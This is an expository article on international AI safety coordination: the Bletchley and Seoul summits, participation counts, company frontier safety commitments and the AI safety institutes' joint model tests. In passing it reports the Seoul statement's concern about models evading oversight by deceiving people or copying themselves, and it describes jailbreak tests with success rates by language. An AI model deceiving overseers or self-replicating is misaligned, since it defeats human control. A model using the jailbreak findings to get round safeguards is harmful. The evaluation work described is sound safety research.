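# International AI Safety Coordination and Whose Risks It Represents

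## How governments coordinate on AI safety, and how representation is counted

International AI safety coordination is the effort by governments, companies and scientists to agree across borders on which dangers of artificial intelligence matter, how to test for them and what to do about them. It took its present shape in November 2023, when the United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Governments have since added more summits, a network of state testing institutes, panels of scientists and a forum at the United Nations. Much of this work concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these models, but people use them nearly everywhere.

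Critics argue that a few powerful states decide for everyone else which dangers count. Defenders reply that agreement among the states where AI developers are based matters most. Judging between these views requires knowing what a government commits to when it joins an international AI safety effort, and what counts as taking part.

### What a government takes on

The least binding instrument is the declaration, a text that governments endorse politically, such as the Bletchley Declaration from the 2023 summit. A government that later ignores a declaration breaks no law and risks only embarrassment.

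Voluntary company commitments require even less of states. AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit, but the host governments took on no obligations under them. A technical network links public bodies that do similar work, such as the AI safety institutes, which test models and study their risks. Its members run joint tests and compare methods, and each government decides whether to act on the results.

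The members of an expert panel advise governments as individuals and do not speak for them. In October 2023, the UN Secretary-General formed one such panel, the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, with 39 members from 33 countries according to the OECD (2025). Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), includes a notice that members need not endorse every point. States have no obligation to follow such a panel's advice or respond to it.

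Only a treaty creates legal duties, and only for states that ratify it, once it has entered into force. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, produced a Framework Convention on AI and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025), a Chinese-led survey, describes it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI, but the convention is an exception. When the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence consulted governments and others, the feedback was that monitoring, verification and enforcement would need treaty obligations first, and that nobody had yet made the case for such functions. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), by the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, calls the international response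 "overwhelmingly non-binding". Any count of signatures in this field therefore consists mostly of signatures on documents that create no legal duties.

### Clubs and universal forums

In a club forum, the convenor or existing members choose who belongs. A universal forum, such as the UN General Assembly, is open to every state by right.

Three international groups took up AI early. The Group of Seven (G7) consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich economies, issued AI principles in 2019. According to the International Telecommunication Union's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, the Global Partnership on AI pairs government representatives with experts from science, business and non-governmental organisations, who chair its working groups together.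 Shortly before the Bletchley summit, Sumaya Nur Adan counted the members from the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania) in *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*. She found four among the OECD's 38 members (Mexico, Turkey, Colombia and Costa Rica) and five among the partnership's 29 (Mexico, Turkey, Brazil, India and Senegal). In 2024, under India's chairmanship, the partnership itself called for more low- and middle-income members.

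A club such as the G7 can also invite non-members. France involved India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt in the G7's AI discussions of 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. France chose these countries, whereas the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which opened in Geneva that July, was open to all 193 UN members under General Assembly resolution 79/325.

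Adan gives three reasons for officials in rich countries to favor small forums. Fewer parties can agree faster. Since a handful of countries host the leading developers, agreement among them might remove much of the global risk for now. Other countries can also adopt what a small group settles, as when more than 130 came to back the OECD's plan for a global minimum tax rate. Adan still thinks small forums are short-sighted, because AI capabilities spread and a regime will eventually need the countries it left out. A single government that fails to stop the publication of a dangerous biological design tool could undo the work of all the others.

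Her historical evidence is weaker than the argument from diffusion, which does not depend on it. She cites the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement as pacts that seemingly faltered because they excluded countries. But France withdrew from the investment talks in 1998, and the European Parliament rejected the counterfeiting pact in 2012, so the decisive opposition to both came from within the negotiating parties.

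Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* argues for many overlapping forums, because several centres of effort protect the whole system against a failure at any one of them. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence finds selective clubs understandable at an early stage, when governments are still experimenting, but harder to defend as the field matures.

### Frontier risks and deployment harms

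The forum's members have to decide which dangers to discuss. Frontier risks are the dangers that researchers and officials attribute to the most capable models, such as help with making weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and loss of human control. Deployment harms come from systems already in use, such as wrong answers in poorly supported languages, discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers who label training data.

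The World Internet Conference describes technologically advanced states as more concerned with frontier breakthroughs, competitive advantage and security risks, and developing countries as more concerned with access to the technology, skills and local uses. This is a broad generalisation, but it is consistent with a poll on AI risks by the UN's advisers, in which respondents from the Western European and Others Group, one of the UN's five regional groups, perceived risks differently from other respondents.

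A single event can belong under both headings. Suppose a model refuses to help with a biological weapon when asked in English, but helps when asked in a language the company barely tested. A weapons specialist will call this a frontier risk. For speakers of that language, it is a dangerous case of a familiar problem, since the same neglect gives them worse answers about medicines and school admissions every day. Better testing in the language would help with both problems, but whether anyone funds it depends a good deal on who sets the agenda.

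### Four stages of taking part

A country, or a community within one, can take part at four stages: being invited to a meeting, setting its agenda, drafting the text, and carrying out what was agreed. The last stage requires money, computing power and trained staff.

Taking part in one stage of international coordination does not guarantee a role in another. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence listed several priorities of some regions that major initiatives had largely left off their agendas: the governance of training data, access to computing power, capacity building, discrimination against marginalised groups, and AI in armed conflict. It attributed these omissions to underrepresentation. That inference is reasonable for most of the list but less so for armed conflict, which has had its own series of summits since 2023. A host might leave it out for that reason alone.

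In the extreme case, a country may have to carry out rules it had no part in drafting. The World Internet Conference complains that developing countries bear heavy compliance burdens but have hardly any influence on the decisions. Little help with those burdens is available. The UN's advisers estimate that a serious effort to build AI capacity would cost $350 million to $1 billion a year, less than 1% of private investment in AI in 2023, and found no global fund with the size and mandate to provide that money.

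A government's signature on a summit statement shows little about its part in drafting the text. The statement from the Paris summit of February 2025, in the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), ends with an alphabetical list of signatory countries, beginning with Armenia. The list shows that Armenia's government accepted the final wording, but not whether an Armenian official proposed a paragraph months earlier or first read the text the night before.

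The OECD principles, the G7's Hiroshima AI Process and the Council of Europe convention are all open to countries beyond those that began them, so a government that joins today accepts wording that others settled without it. Okolo and Raji (2026) criticize this pattern in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, arguing that frameworks such as the OECD's gain ground worldwide although most countries in what they call the Global Majority had no part in making them.

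### Two counts and their limits

The best-known figures on participation come from *Governing AI for Humanity*, which counts how many of seven cross-regional AI initiatives outside the UN system each UN member state was party to. The seven were the OECD principles and the G20 principles (both 2019), the group that drafted the Council of Europe convention (2022–2024), a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022), a G7 ministers' statement (2023), the Bletchley Declaration (2023) and the Seoul Ministerial Declaration (2024). Membership of the European Union or the African Union alone did not count. Seven countries were party to all seven initiatives, 44 to only one or two, and 118 to none.

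| UN regional group | Member states | In none of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Western European and Others | 29 | 0 |
| Eastern European | 23 | 1 |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| African | 54 | 48 |

One of the seven texts is a statement by G7 ministers, so the choice of sample ensured that only the seven G7 members could be party to all seven. The finding that 118 states were party to none is more informative, because the sample includes several initiatives with wider membership.

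The report states the limits of its sample. The sample leaves out two General Assembly resolutions from 2024 and the ethics recommendation that UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture organisation, adopted in 2021. It also leaves out regional texts, such as the strategy that the 55-member African Union released in July 2024. A country can therefore be one of the 118 even if it has an AI policy, a regional framework and a vote in the General Assembly.

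Later accounts tend to omit these limits. A year later, the World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025) reported that 118 countries were outside any significant international effort to govern AI, although the Paris statement had already been signed and the count still excluded the UN texts. Chesterman, who discloses that he was the advisory body's principal researcher, describes its sample of prominent initiatives as "the seven most important". The ITU goes further, writing that more than 100 countries have no meaningful voice in AI governance. That may well be true, but counting endorsements cannot establish how much influence countries have.

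The second count comes from the *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), which scores 40 countries on their readiness. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who introduces the index, also co-led the World Internet Conference survey that uses it to report that only six of the 40 countries had signed all five key international declarations and initiatives on AI safety: the United States, the United Kingdom, Singapore, France, South Korea and Japan.

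"Signed" is too strong a word here, because one of the five items is a meeting, the first gathering of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. The other four are the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul ministerial statement, and two texts on military AI from summits in 2023 and 2024. The index's table shows that Germany and the Netherlands joined all four texts but missed the meeting, so without it the number of countries that joined every item rises from six to eight. Counting only Bletchley and Seoul, the two items that are safety declarations in the ordinary sense, the number is 20, half the countries surveyed.

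The choice of countries matters as much, because South Africa is the only African state among the 40 and it appears in none of the five government items. The index can therefore show uneven participation among large and mostly well-off countries, but it provides almost no information about Africa, where the UN's advisers found the widest gap.

Both counts also cover only governments. As Chesterman points out, a small number of private companies make many of the most important decisions (what gets built, how quickly, with what safeguards, when it goes on sale). Strong powers over those companies remain mainly with the states where the companies, their chips and their largest markets are located. All 193 UN members could sign a declaration without changing who makes these decisions.

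### States, people and affected groups

Even a perfect count of governments depends on the unit chosen. Counting by state gives India and Tuvalu equal weight, in keeping with the legal equality of states. By that measure, 118 of 193 states were outside the seven initiatives.

Counting people instead of states nearly reverses the result. The sample includes the G20 principles, and the G20's members, which include China, India, Indonesia and Brazil, have more than half of the world's population. So although most states were in none of the initiatives, most people lived in a state that was in at least one. The Global Partnership on AI is a clearer example. Only five of its 29 members in 2023 were from the Global South, but one of them was India, which has more people than all the partnership's rich members combined.

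Neither method identifies the people a given system harms. Canada has a perfect score in the UN table, so by that measure an Inuktitut speaker in Nunavut is fully represented, whether or not any model works in her language. A data labeller in Nairobi may have very different interests from Kenya's trade ministry. Okolo and Raji partly account for this in their definition of the Global Majority, which covers countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have been economically marginalized and whose communities have been treated as racial minorities. Counting by affected group comes closest to measuring whose risks the coordination represents, but it is also the hardest method to carry out, because these groups cross borders and overlap, and somebody has to decide who may speak for them.

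## The Bletchley and Seoul summits, 2023–2024

In June 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, agreed with US President Joe Biden to host an international summit on the risks and regulation of AI, according to Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Delegates met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The British government had decided beforehand which dangers the summit would cover and whom to invite.

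### Why frontier AI

The UK government explained the choice of subject in its introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023). It focused on two dangers of frontier AI. The first was misuse, such as an attacker getting help with a biological or cyber attack. The second was loss of control over advanced systems that people would want to keep aligned with their intentions. The main reason for this focus was that AI was advancing quickly. Far more powerful models might come out soon, and even their developers sometimes could not predict what the models would be able to do.

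Misinformation, discrimination and mass automation stayed off the main agenda. The government said it did not mean to minimise them, but thought that existing international work and each country's own policies could address them better. It pointed to the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima AI Process.

That division of labour suited the United Kingdom, which took part in all four. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, the only African governments at Bletchley, did not belong in 2023 to any of the bodies behind them. They could discuss AI-assisted weapons at the summit, but the British plan left discrimination and job losses to forums they were not part of, or to their own legislation. The British list also omitted UNESCO, which includes nearly every country and whose members had adopted a recommendation on AI ethics two years earlier. Adan had warned before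 the summit that an early emphasis on the spread of dangerous technology could create mistrust among countries that see controls on that spread as an obstacle to development.

Other critics objected to the term "frontier model" itself. In July 2023 Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called it an "undefinable moving-target term that excludes the existing models from governance", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. He was right that the target moves, because each new flagship model shifts the threshold. But the British definition covers models that match the best available, so it included the leading systems of 2023. It left out most older and simpler software, such as a program that screens job applicants, regardless of how many people it harmed.

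### The guest list

Matt Clifford, a technology investor who helped organise the summit as Sunak's representative, said it would have about 100 places. He cited the small venue and a wish to keep the meeting focused, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). About 150 people attended. The UK government had said it wanted a small number of countries, academics, companies and civil society representatives "who have already done thinking in this area". This loose criterion favours governments that can already afford AI specialists.

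Another UK government document titled *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the confirmed attendees: 27 foreign governments, 46 academic and civil society organisations, 40 mostly commercial organisations and seven multilateral ones. The governments included Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda. Chile is missing from that list but appears in the Declaration. These nine Global South countries make up about a third of the 28 states in the Declaration, or nearly half if Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates are also counted. Even the lower share is well above what Adan found in the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI.

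Still, no government from the Caribbean, Central Asia or the Pacific islands attended. Among the 46 academic and civil society organisations, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights was the only African one. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI* reports that more than 100 civil society groups and trade unions signed an open letter calling the summit "a missed opportunity".

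### China and the second day

Inviting China caused a dispute within Sunak's party. In a speech on 26 October, Sunak argued that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. An agreement without China would omit one of the two countries where most frontier developers work. Liz Truss, his predecessor as prime minister, asked him to withdraw the invitation because she believed Beijing regarded AI as a means of state control.

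Another reason to invite governments outside the Western group, Adan argued, is that they may build rival coalitions if left out. She pointed to the AI study group that China had just announced within BRICS, which then consisted of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa.

The British government admitted China to only part of the Bletchley summit. *The AI Seoul Summit*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, explains that the hosts of both summits invited China only to the ministerial meeting. On Bletchley's second day, a smaller group met without China: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union, together with leading AI companies.

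This group discussed the most practical matter of the summit, testing new models before and after release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's record of the session, reports that governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate the frontier models "developed within their countries". They would work with other governments that have "aligned interests and relevant capabilities" and, if they could do so safely, share results with the countries where a company will deploy the model. The record turns to developing countries at the end, where participants agreed to seek, "as appropriate", to support testing capability there.

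Under this plan, the government of a country that uses a model but does not build one depends on others for the test results. The statement leaves that government responsible for protecting its citizens but gives it no right to see a test or ask for one. The simplest explanation for the makeup of the second-day group is that the United Kingdom chose its close partners. Its chair's summary refers to the "existing close partnership" between the governments and companies in the room. Distrust of China cannot explain the whole arrangement, since Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria were also outside the group.

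### The Bletchley Declaration

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) contains ten unnumbered paragraphs. All the countries attending agreed to it on the first day of the summit, so officials must have settled most of the wording before the ministers met, and nothing ministers said in the later sessions could change it.

The first two paragraphs of the Bletchley Declaration are about AI's benefits. The signatories affirm that AI should be safe, "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", and note that people already encounter it in housing, employment, education, health and justice. They want it to serve public services, food security, science and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

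The third paragraph covers the risks of this everyday use. The signatories welcome existing international efforts to address them and list many matters that need attention, including human rights, fairness, accountability, privacy and "bias mitigation". They add the danger of manipulated and deceptive content, and call all of these issues "critically important". Deployment harms therefore come first in the text, a point that critics of the summit's narrow focus tend to overlook.

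The Bletchley Declaration addresses frontier AI in its fourth paragraph, which sets the priorities. It distinguishes intentional misuse from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The signatories are "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about frontier systems that amplify risks such as disinformation. They see potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and call understanding and acting on these risks especially urgent.

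In the fifth paragraph, the governments resolve to cooperate on the broad range of AI risks and to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation on frontier risks in particular. They accept that countries may regulate differently and should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach. In the sixth paragraph, on development, they mention the digital divide and welcome policies "that could help developing countries strengthen AI capacity building", but do not say who would pay for them.

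The seventh assigns companies that build frontier systems a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, through testing and other measures, and encourages them to be open about their plans. CSIS overstates this when it summarises it as a call on developers to submit their frontier models for safety testing. The Declaration does not require companies to submit anything, and the plan for state-led testing came from the smaller group the next day.

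The last three paragraphs set out what the governments will do. They will identify shared frontier risks and build a common scientific understanding of them. Each will develop its own risk-based policies, collaborating "as appropriate". They will also support an inclusive research network on frontier safety, keep up a global dialogue and meet again in 2024. These commitments are modest, but they led to a scientific assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They include no budget, no deadline beyond the next meeting and no equivalent work on bias or discrimination.

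The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that participants disagreed about which risks to address first, and that many suggested addressing them simultaneously. Some noted that developing countries might have little access to the technology needed to build AI but would still feel its effects, and asked for current harms to receive "the same energy, cross-disciplinary expertise, and urgency" as frontier risks. The summary does not attribute these remarks to particular governments, so readers cannot tell whether Kenya or Canada, for example, made them.

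The chair also collected eight more ambitious ideas for later summits. They included a legal basis for voluntary commitments, a presumption that a model is dangerous until its developer proves otherwise, tests early in training and, last on the list, equity.

Developing countries received one offer of money. The United Kingdom, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others announced £80 million (roughly $100 million) for AI for Development, a programme to work with innovators and institutions across Africa. The sum was useful but small compared with the yearly need that the UN's advisers later estimated.

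### 28 states and 4.9 billion people

A week after the summit, the British technology department told Parliament that the 28 signatory governments represented "a majority of the world's population and economy". The statement, the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), gives no figures to support this. The population claim is easy to check against the UN's *World Population Prospects 2022*, which projected a world population of 8,045 million for mid-2023.

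Of the 193 UN member states, 28 signed the Bletchley Declaration in their own name, and they had about 4.896 billion inhabitants. The European Union also signed. Six of its 27 members (France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain) had signed for themselves, so counting the EU's signature for the rest adds 21 states.

| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | States | Share of UN members | People (millions) | Share of world population |
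|---|---|---|---|---|
| China and India | 2 | 1.0% | 2,854 | 35.5% |
| The other 26 states | 26 | 13.5% | 2,042 | 25.4% |
| All that signed in their own name | 28 | 14.5% | 4,896 | 60.9% |
| Added by the EU's signature | 21 | 10.9% | 172 | 2.1% |
| Total with the EU | 49 | 25.4% | 5,068 | 63.0% |

About 15% of states signed the Bletchley Declaration, but most people lived in a state that signed, partly because India has about 1.4 billion people. Counting the EU's signature for all its member states greatly increases the number of states but barely changes the number of people covered. It is also generous, because the EU signs only within its own powers, and members such as Poland and Greece had no delegations of their own at Bletchley. New Zealand joined the Declaration in October 2024, bringing the number of individual signatories to 29 and adding about five million people.

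The British claim to a majority depends on both China and India, because without either one the share of people falls to 43%. Sunak therefore could not have made the claim if he had not invited China.

The states that did not sign the Declaration were on average much smaller than those that did, but some were large. Pakistan, Bangladesh, Russia, Mexico, Ethiopia, Egypt and the Democratic Republic of the Congo together had more than a billion people. Three of Africa's 54 states signed. They had about 290 million people, or about a fifth of the continent's population, and three quarters of those people lived in Nigeria.

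### Leaders and ministers in Seoul

South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the next summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders met online on the first day, and ministers met in Seoul on the second. The hosts added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda alongside safety. Sceptics thought this diluted what had made Bletchley distinctive, and CSIS finds some merit in that criticism. For developing countries, the wider agenda was closer to what participants at Bletchley had asked for.

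The split between an inner and an outer group became more visible in Seoul, where each now had its own text. The leaders' text, the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), came from ten states and the EU, the same participants as on Bletchley's second day. The states were the G7 countries plus Australia, Singapore and South Korea. Together they made up 5% of UN members and, by the same 2023 population figures, 11% of the world's people.

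These leaders supported the creation of AI safety institutes and cooperation between them, and annexed a statement of intent on AI safety science. They also recognised that "all states will be affected" by AI and promised to include a wide range of international stakeholders in discussions about governing it, but none of these leaders represented an African, Latin American or South Asian government.

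Ministers from 27 states and an EU representative agreed to the second text, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). It describes two severe risks in some detail. A model could meaningfully help non-state actors who want chemical or biological weapons, or it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The statement does not present cyberattack or disinformation, both prominent at Bletchley, as severe risks.

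On inclusivity, the ministers wanted testing methods that account for cultural and linguistic diversity. They also supported training, joint research with developing countries, and those countries' participation in discussions. Like the Bletchley Declaration, their statement contains no budget for any of this.

China attended the ministers' session in person but did not sign. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* says that Chinese representatives took part in the safety discussions but does not explain why China did not sign. Brazil and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley, are also missing from the signatories, although the EU's signature covers Ireland. Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories.

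The largest difference between the two summits was the share of the world's people that the signatory states represented. It fell from 61% to 42%, almost entirely because China signed only the Bletchley text, while the number of signatory states went from 28 to 27. If the EU's other members are counted, each text covers 49 states, but only the Bletchley text covers a majority of the world's people.

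### Was Singapore the only Southeast Asian delegation?

*Missing SEA(t)*, an article in the student-run foreign affairs publication Glimpse from the Globe, claims that Singapore was the only Southeast Asian delegation at Seoul. This is true of the leaders' session but not of the whole summit, because the UK government's official participant list, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), also includes the Philippines, and both Indonesia and the Philippines signed the Ministerial Statement. Singapore, Indonesia and the Philippines had also endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and together they have more than half of Southeast Asia's population.

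The criticism is stronger once corrected. Indonesia and the Philippines joined the wider texts, but Singapore, with six million people, was the only Southeast Asian country in the group that met at leaders' level. Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam joined none of the texts.

The article does not mention that eight states that signed the Ministerial Statement are absent from the list of participants: Chile, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Nigeria. The list may be incomplete, as the one for Bletchley evidently was. If it is accurate, Rwanda was the only one of the three African signatories with a delegation at the summit, and Kenya and Nigeria endorsed a statement on a discussion they had not attended.

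A government might stay away from a summit for several reasons. Podar, Baffour and colleagues, in *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, a report by youth advocates from the Global South, suggest that it may not have been invited, may have lacked the staff and resources to contribute, or may have found few of its concerns on the agenda. *Missing SEA(t)* adds that Southeast Asian governments may avoid meetings that would seem to align them with Washington or Beijing. These reasons call for different remedies. An invitation helps only in the first case, and a travel budget would not help a government that is deliberately staying away.

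Podar and colleagues propose a consultation after each summit to let governments that did not attend comment on the resolutions and suggest topics for the next one. This would be cheap and would keep the summit small, but it would come too late to affect a text that others had already agreed, unless the next host took the comments seriously.

### Who sets the thresholds

In Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which were separate from the governments' agreements. The text is available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Nine of the companies were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and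 Zhipu.ai from China. Zhipu.ai joined even though the Chinese government did not sign the ministers' text.

Under the commitments, each company assesses the risks of its frontier models, including before release, and sets thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced. It checks how close a model is to those thresholds and explains how it will stay below them. If it cannot, it promises not to develop or deploy the model at all. Each company was to publish a framework describing these measures before the next summit, in Paris.

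In the Ministerial Statement, governments planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify the level at which frontier risks become severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. They did not say which government or body would write the proposals. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, said in the UK government's press release that companies would set the thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, and that countries would collaborate to set thresholds "where risks become severe".

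Under the Seoul arrangement, each company decided whether a risk had crossed the "intolerable" threshold and promised to stop if it had. A government that called a risk "severe" was giving a warning.

Outsiders can influence that decision, but the text limits which ones. Thresholds "should be defined with input from trusted actors", including, "as appropriate", the government of the country where the company has its headquarters. The original sixteen companies had six such home governments: the United States, Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. The United Kingdom, the co-host, was not among them because Google signed for its London-based laboratory, DeepMind. In another press release, the UK government wrote more broadly that developers would take input from "governments and AI Safety Institutes".

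Suppose an American model gives someone in Manila useful instructions for a chemical weapon. The Philippine government has signed a statement recognising this danger, but the commitments do not entitle it to advise on where to set the threshold. Companies only have to explain how, "if at all", they involve outside governments, civil society, academics and the public.

This design has a reasonable defence. Home governments have the strongest legal power over a company, and companies could begin at once, whereas dozens of governments might have argued for years over a common threshold. A company might also show its own government dangerous test results that it would not show to many governments. These are good reasons for home governments to see sensitive evidence and act on it, but weaker reasons for excluding other governments from first deciding how much risk is acceptable, because that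 decision does not require access to secrets.

The defence also depends on the companies doing what they promised. Four more joined in February 2025: Nvidia and Magic from the United States, and MiniMax and 01.ai from China (MLex, 2025). *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, all of them among the 20 signatories. IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and the three Chinese signatories are not on the list.

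*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks and found a median score of about 18%. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would have scored 54%, so the low scores do not simply reflect an impossible standard. The paper also found many promises so vague that an outsider could not predict what a company would decide, or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

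## The network of AI safety institutes and what its tests cover

Checking whether a company keeps its safety promises requires people outside the company who can test its models, such as the staff of the AI safety institutes.

### Ten members, one of them African

The institutes' international network grew out of the leaders' statement of intent in Seoul. On 21 November 2024, ten institutes and government offices launched it in San Francisco. They came from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as "technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety".

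This is almost the same group that met at leaders' level in Seoul. Kenya is the only addition, and Germany and Italy have no seat of their own, although the Commission represents the EU as a whole.

The network does not appear to have published any rule for joining. A government evidently needs an institute or similar office to represent it, but having one does not guarantee membership. The Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi includes India, Brazil and China in its survey of existing and planned institutes, but none belongs to the network. It is unclear whether any has asked to join. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network still had its original ten members when it met in Seoul in 2026, so Kenya remains the only African member.

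In early December 2025, at a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and announces that the United Kingdom will coordinate the network. The press release does not discuss the removal of "Safety" from the name, which MLex reported under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The British institute had already replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name.

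The new name fairly describes the network's three joint tests. The reports on them state that the institutes mainly wanted to improve their methods, and that findings about particular models were secondary. But a body has less reason to act on a dangerous result if its purpose is to measure AI rather than to make it safe.

### What it takes to test a model

The network's second joint test, on languages, illustrates how the institutes work together. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes each step. The institutes first chose the harms to test for and collected prompts in English, some harmful and some innocent. They translated the prompts by machine and by hand, and native speakers checked the translations. Singapore's institute then ran the prompts on two models under fixed settings and saved the answers.

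Another AI model, known as the judge, then labelled every answer as acceptable or unacceptable and noted whether it was a refusal. Human annotators reviewed the same answers, and where their label differed from the judge's, the human label counted. The institutes then calculated the share of acceptable answers for each language and type of harm.

Small differences in how a test is run can change the score. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' report on the 2024 pilot, reports that the American and Singaporean institutes gave the same model the same school mathematics problems and got scores of 96.4% and 89.9%. When they compared their code, they found that they had set different length limits and extracted the answers differently. After a correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. On a reading test, the institutes wrote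 their instructions differently, and the scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7.

An institute also needs access to the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, because its developer has published the numbers that make it work. For a closed model, testers depend on the company for access, especially before release. Orembo (2026) points out in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* that the institutes get this early access through voluntary arrangements. A company can presumably end them.

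The hardware needed to test a model varies greatly with its size. The model in the pilot, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, has 405 billion parameters. These take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, so a tester needs at least eleven chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load the model. Google's Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters, fits on one such chip. Testers can rent chips or compress the model, though compression can affect results, according to the pilot report.

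Skilled people may be harder to find than chips. The report on the language test names 46 contributors. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), Australia drew on five outside research groups for a later test of AI agents. These included the Gradient Institute and Data61, which is part of the national science agency. Many countries have no such groups. France's institute advises evaluators with few resources to ask first which decision a test will inform, and to begin with a small test.

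A government without a testing team can read others' results, but it has no say in which languages and harms they examine. Telugu is a major language of southern India, but India is not in the network, so Canada's institute handled the Telugu part of the language test. A single native speaker corrected the machine translations and judged the answers. India has the experts to run its own tests, but most countries outside the network do not and would have to rely on what the members publish.

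### Three joint tests

| Test | Models | Languages | What the institutes measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October–November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 14 | Mathematics, reading and multilingual ability |
| Language test, published February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | 10 | Answers to harmful requests and attempts to trick the model |
| Agent test, published July 2025 | Two unnamed models | 9 | Handling of fraud and private data, with separate cybersecurity tasks |

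The pilot measured ability rather than safety. The American institute found that Llama performed best in English and substantially worse in languages with little training data, such as Yoruba and Swahili. The institute gave the model worked examples only in English, which may have widened the gap.

Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second test (Singapore AI Safety Institute, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2025). The ten languages were English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The full set contained 699 prompts per language on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its instructions).

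On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Vij and colleagues found that most other languages lagged slightly behind English, and that none fell more than about 10 to 15% below it. The gaps were much larger for jailbreaking. In Japan's own run, attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. In Kiswahili and Korean, only about half of at least one model's answers to such attacks were acceptable. Weak safeguards are therefore a problem for some rich countries too. English, however, scored lower than other languages on privacy.

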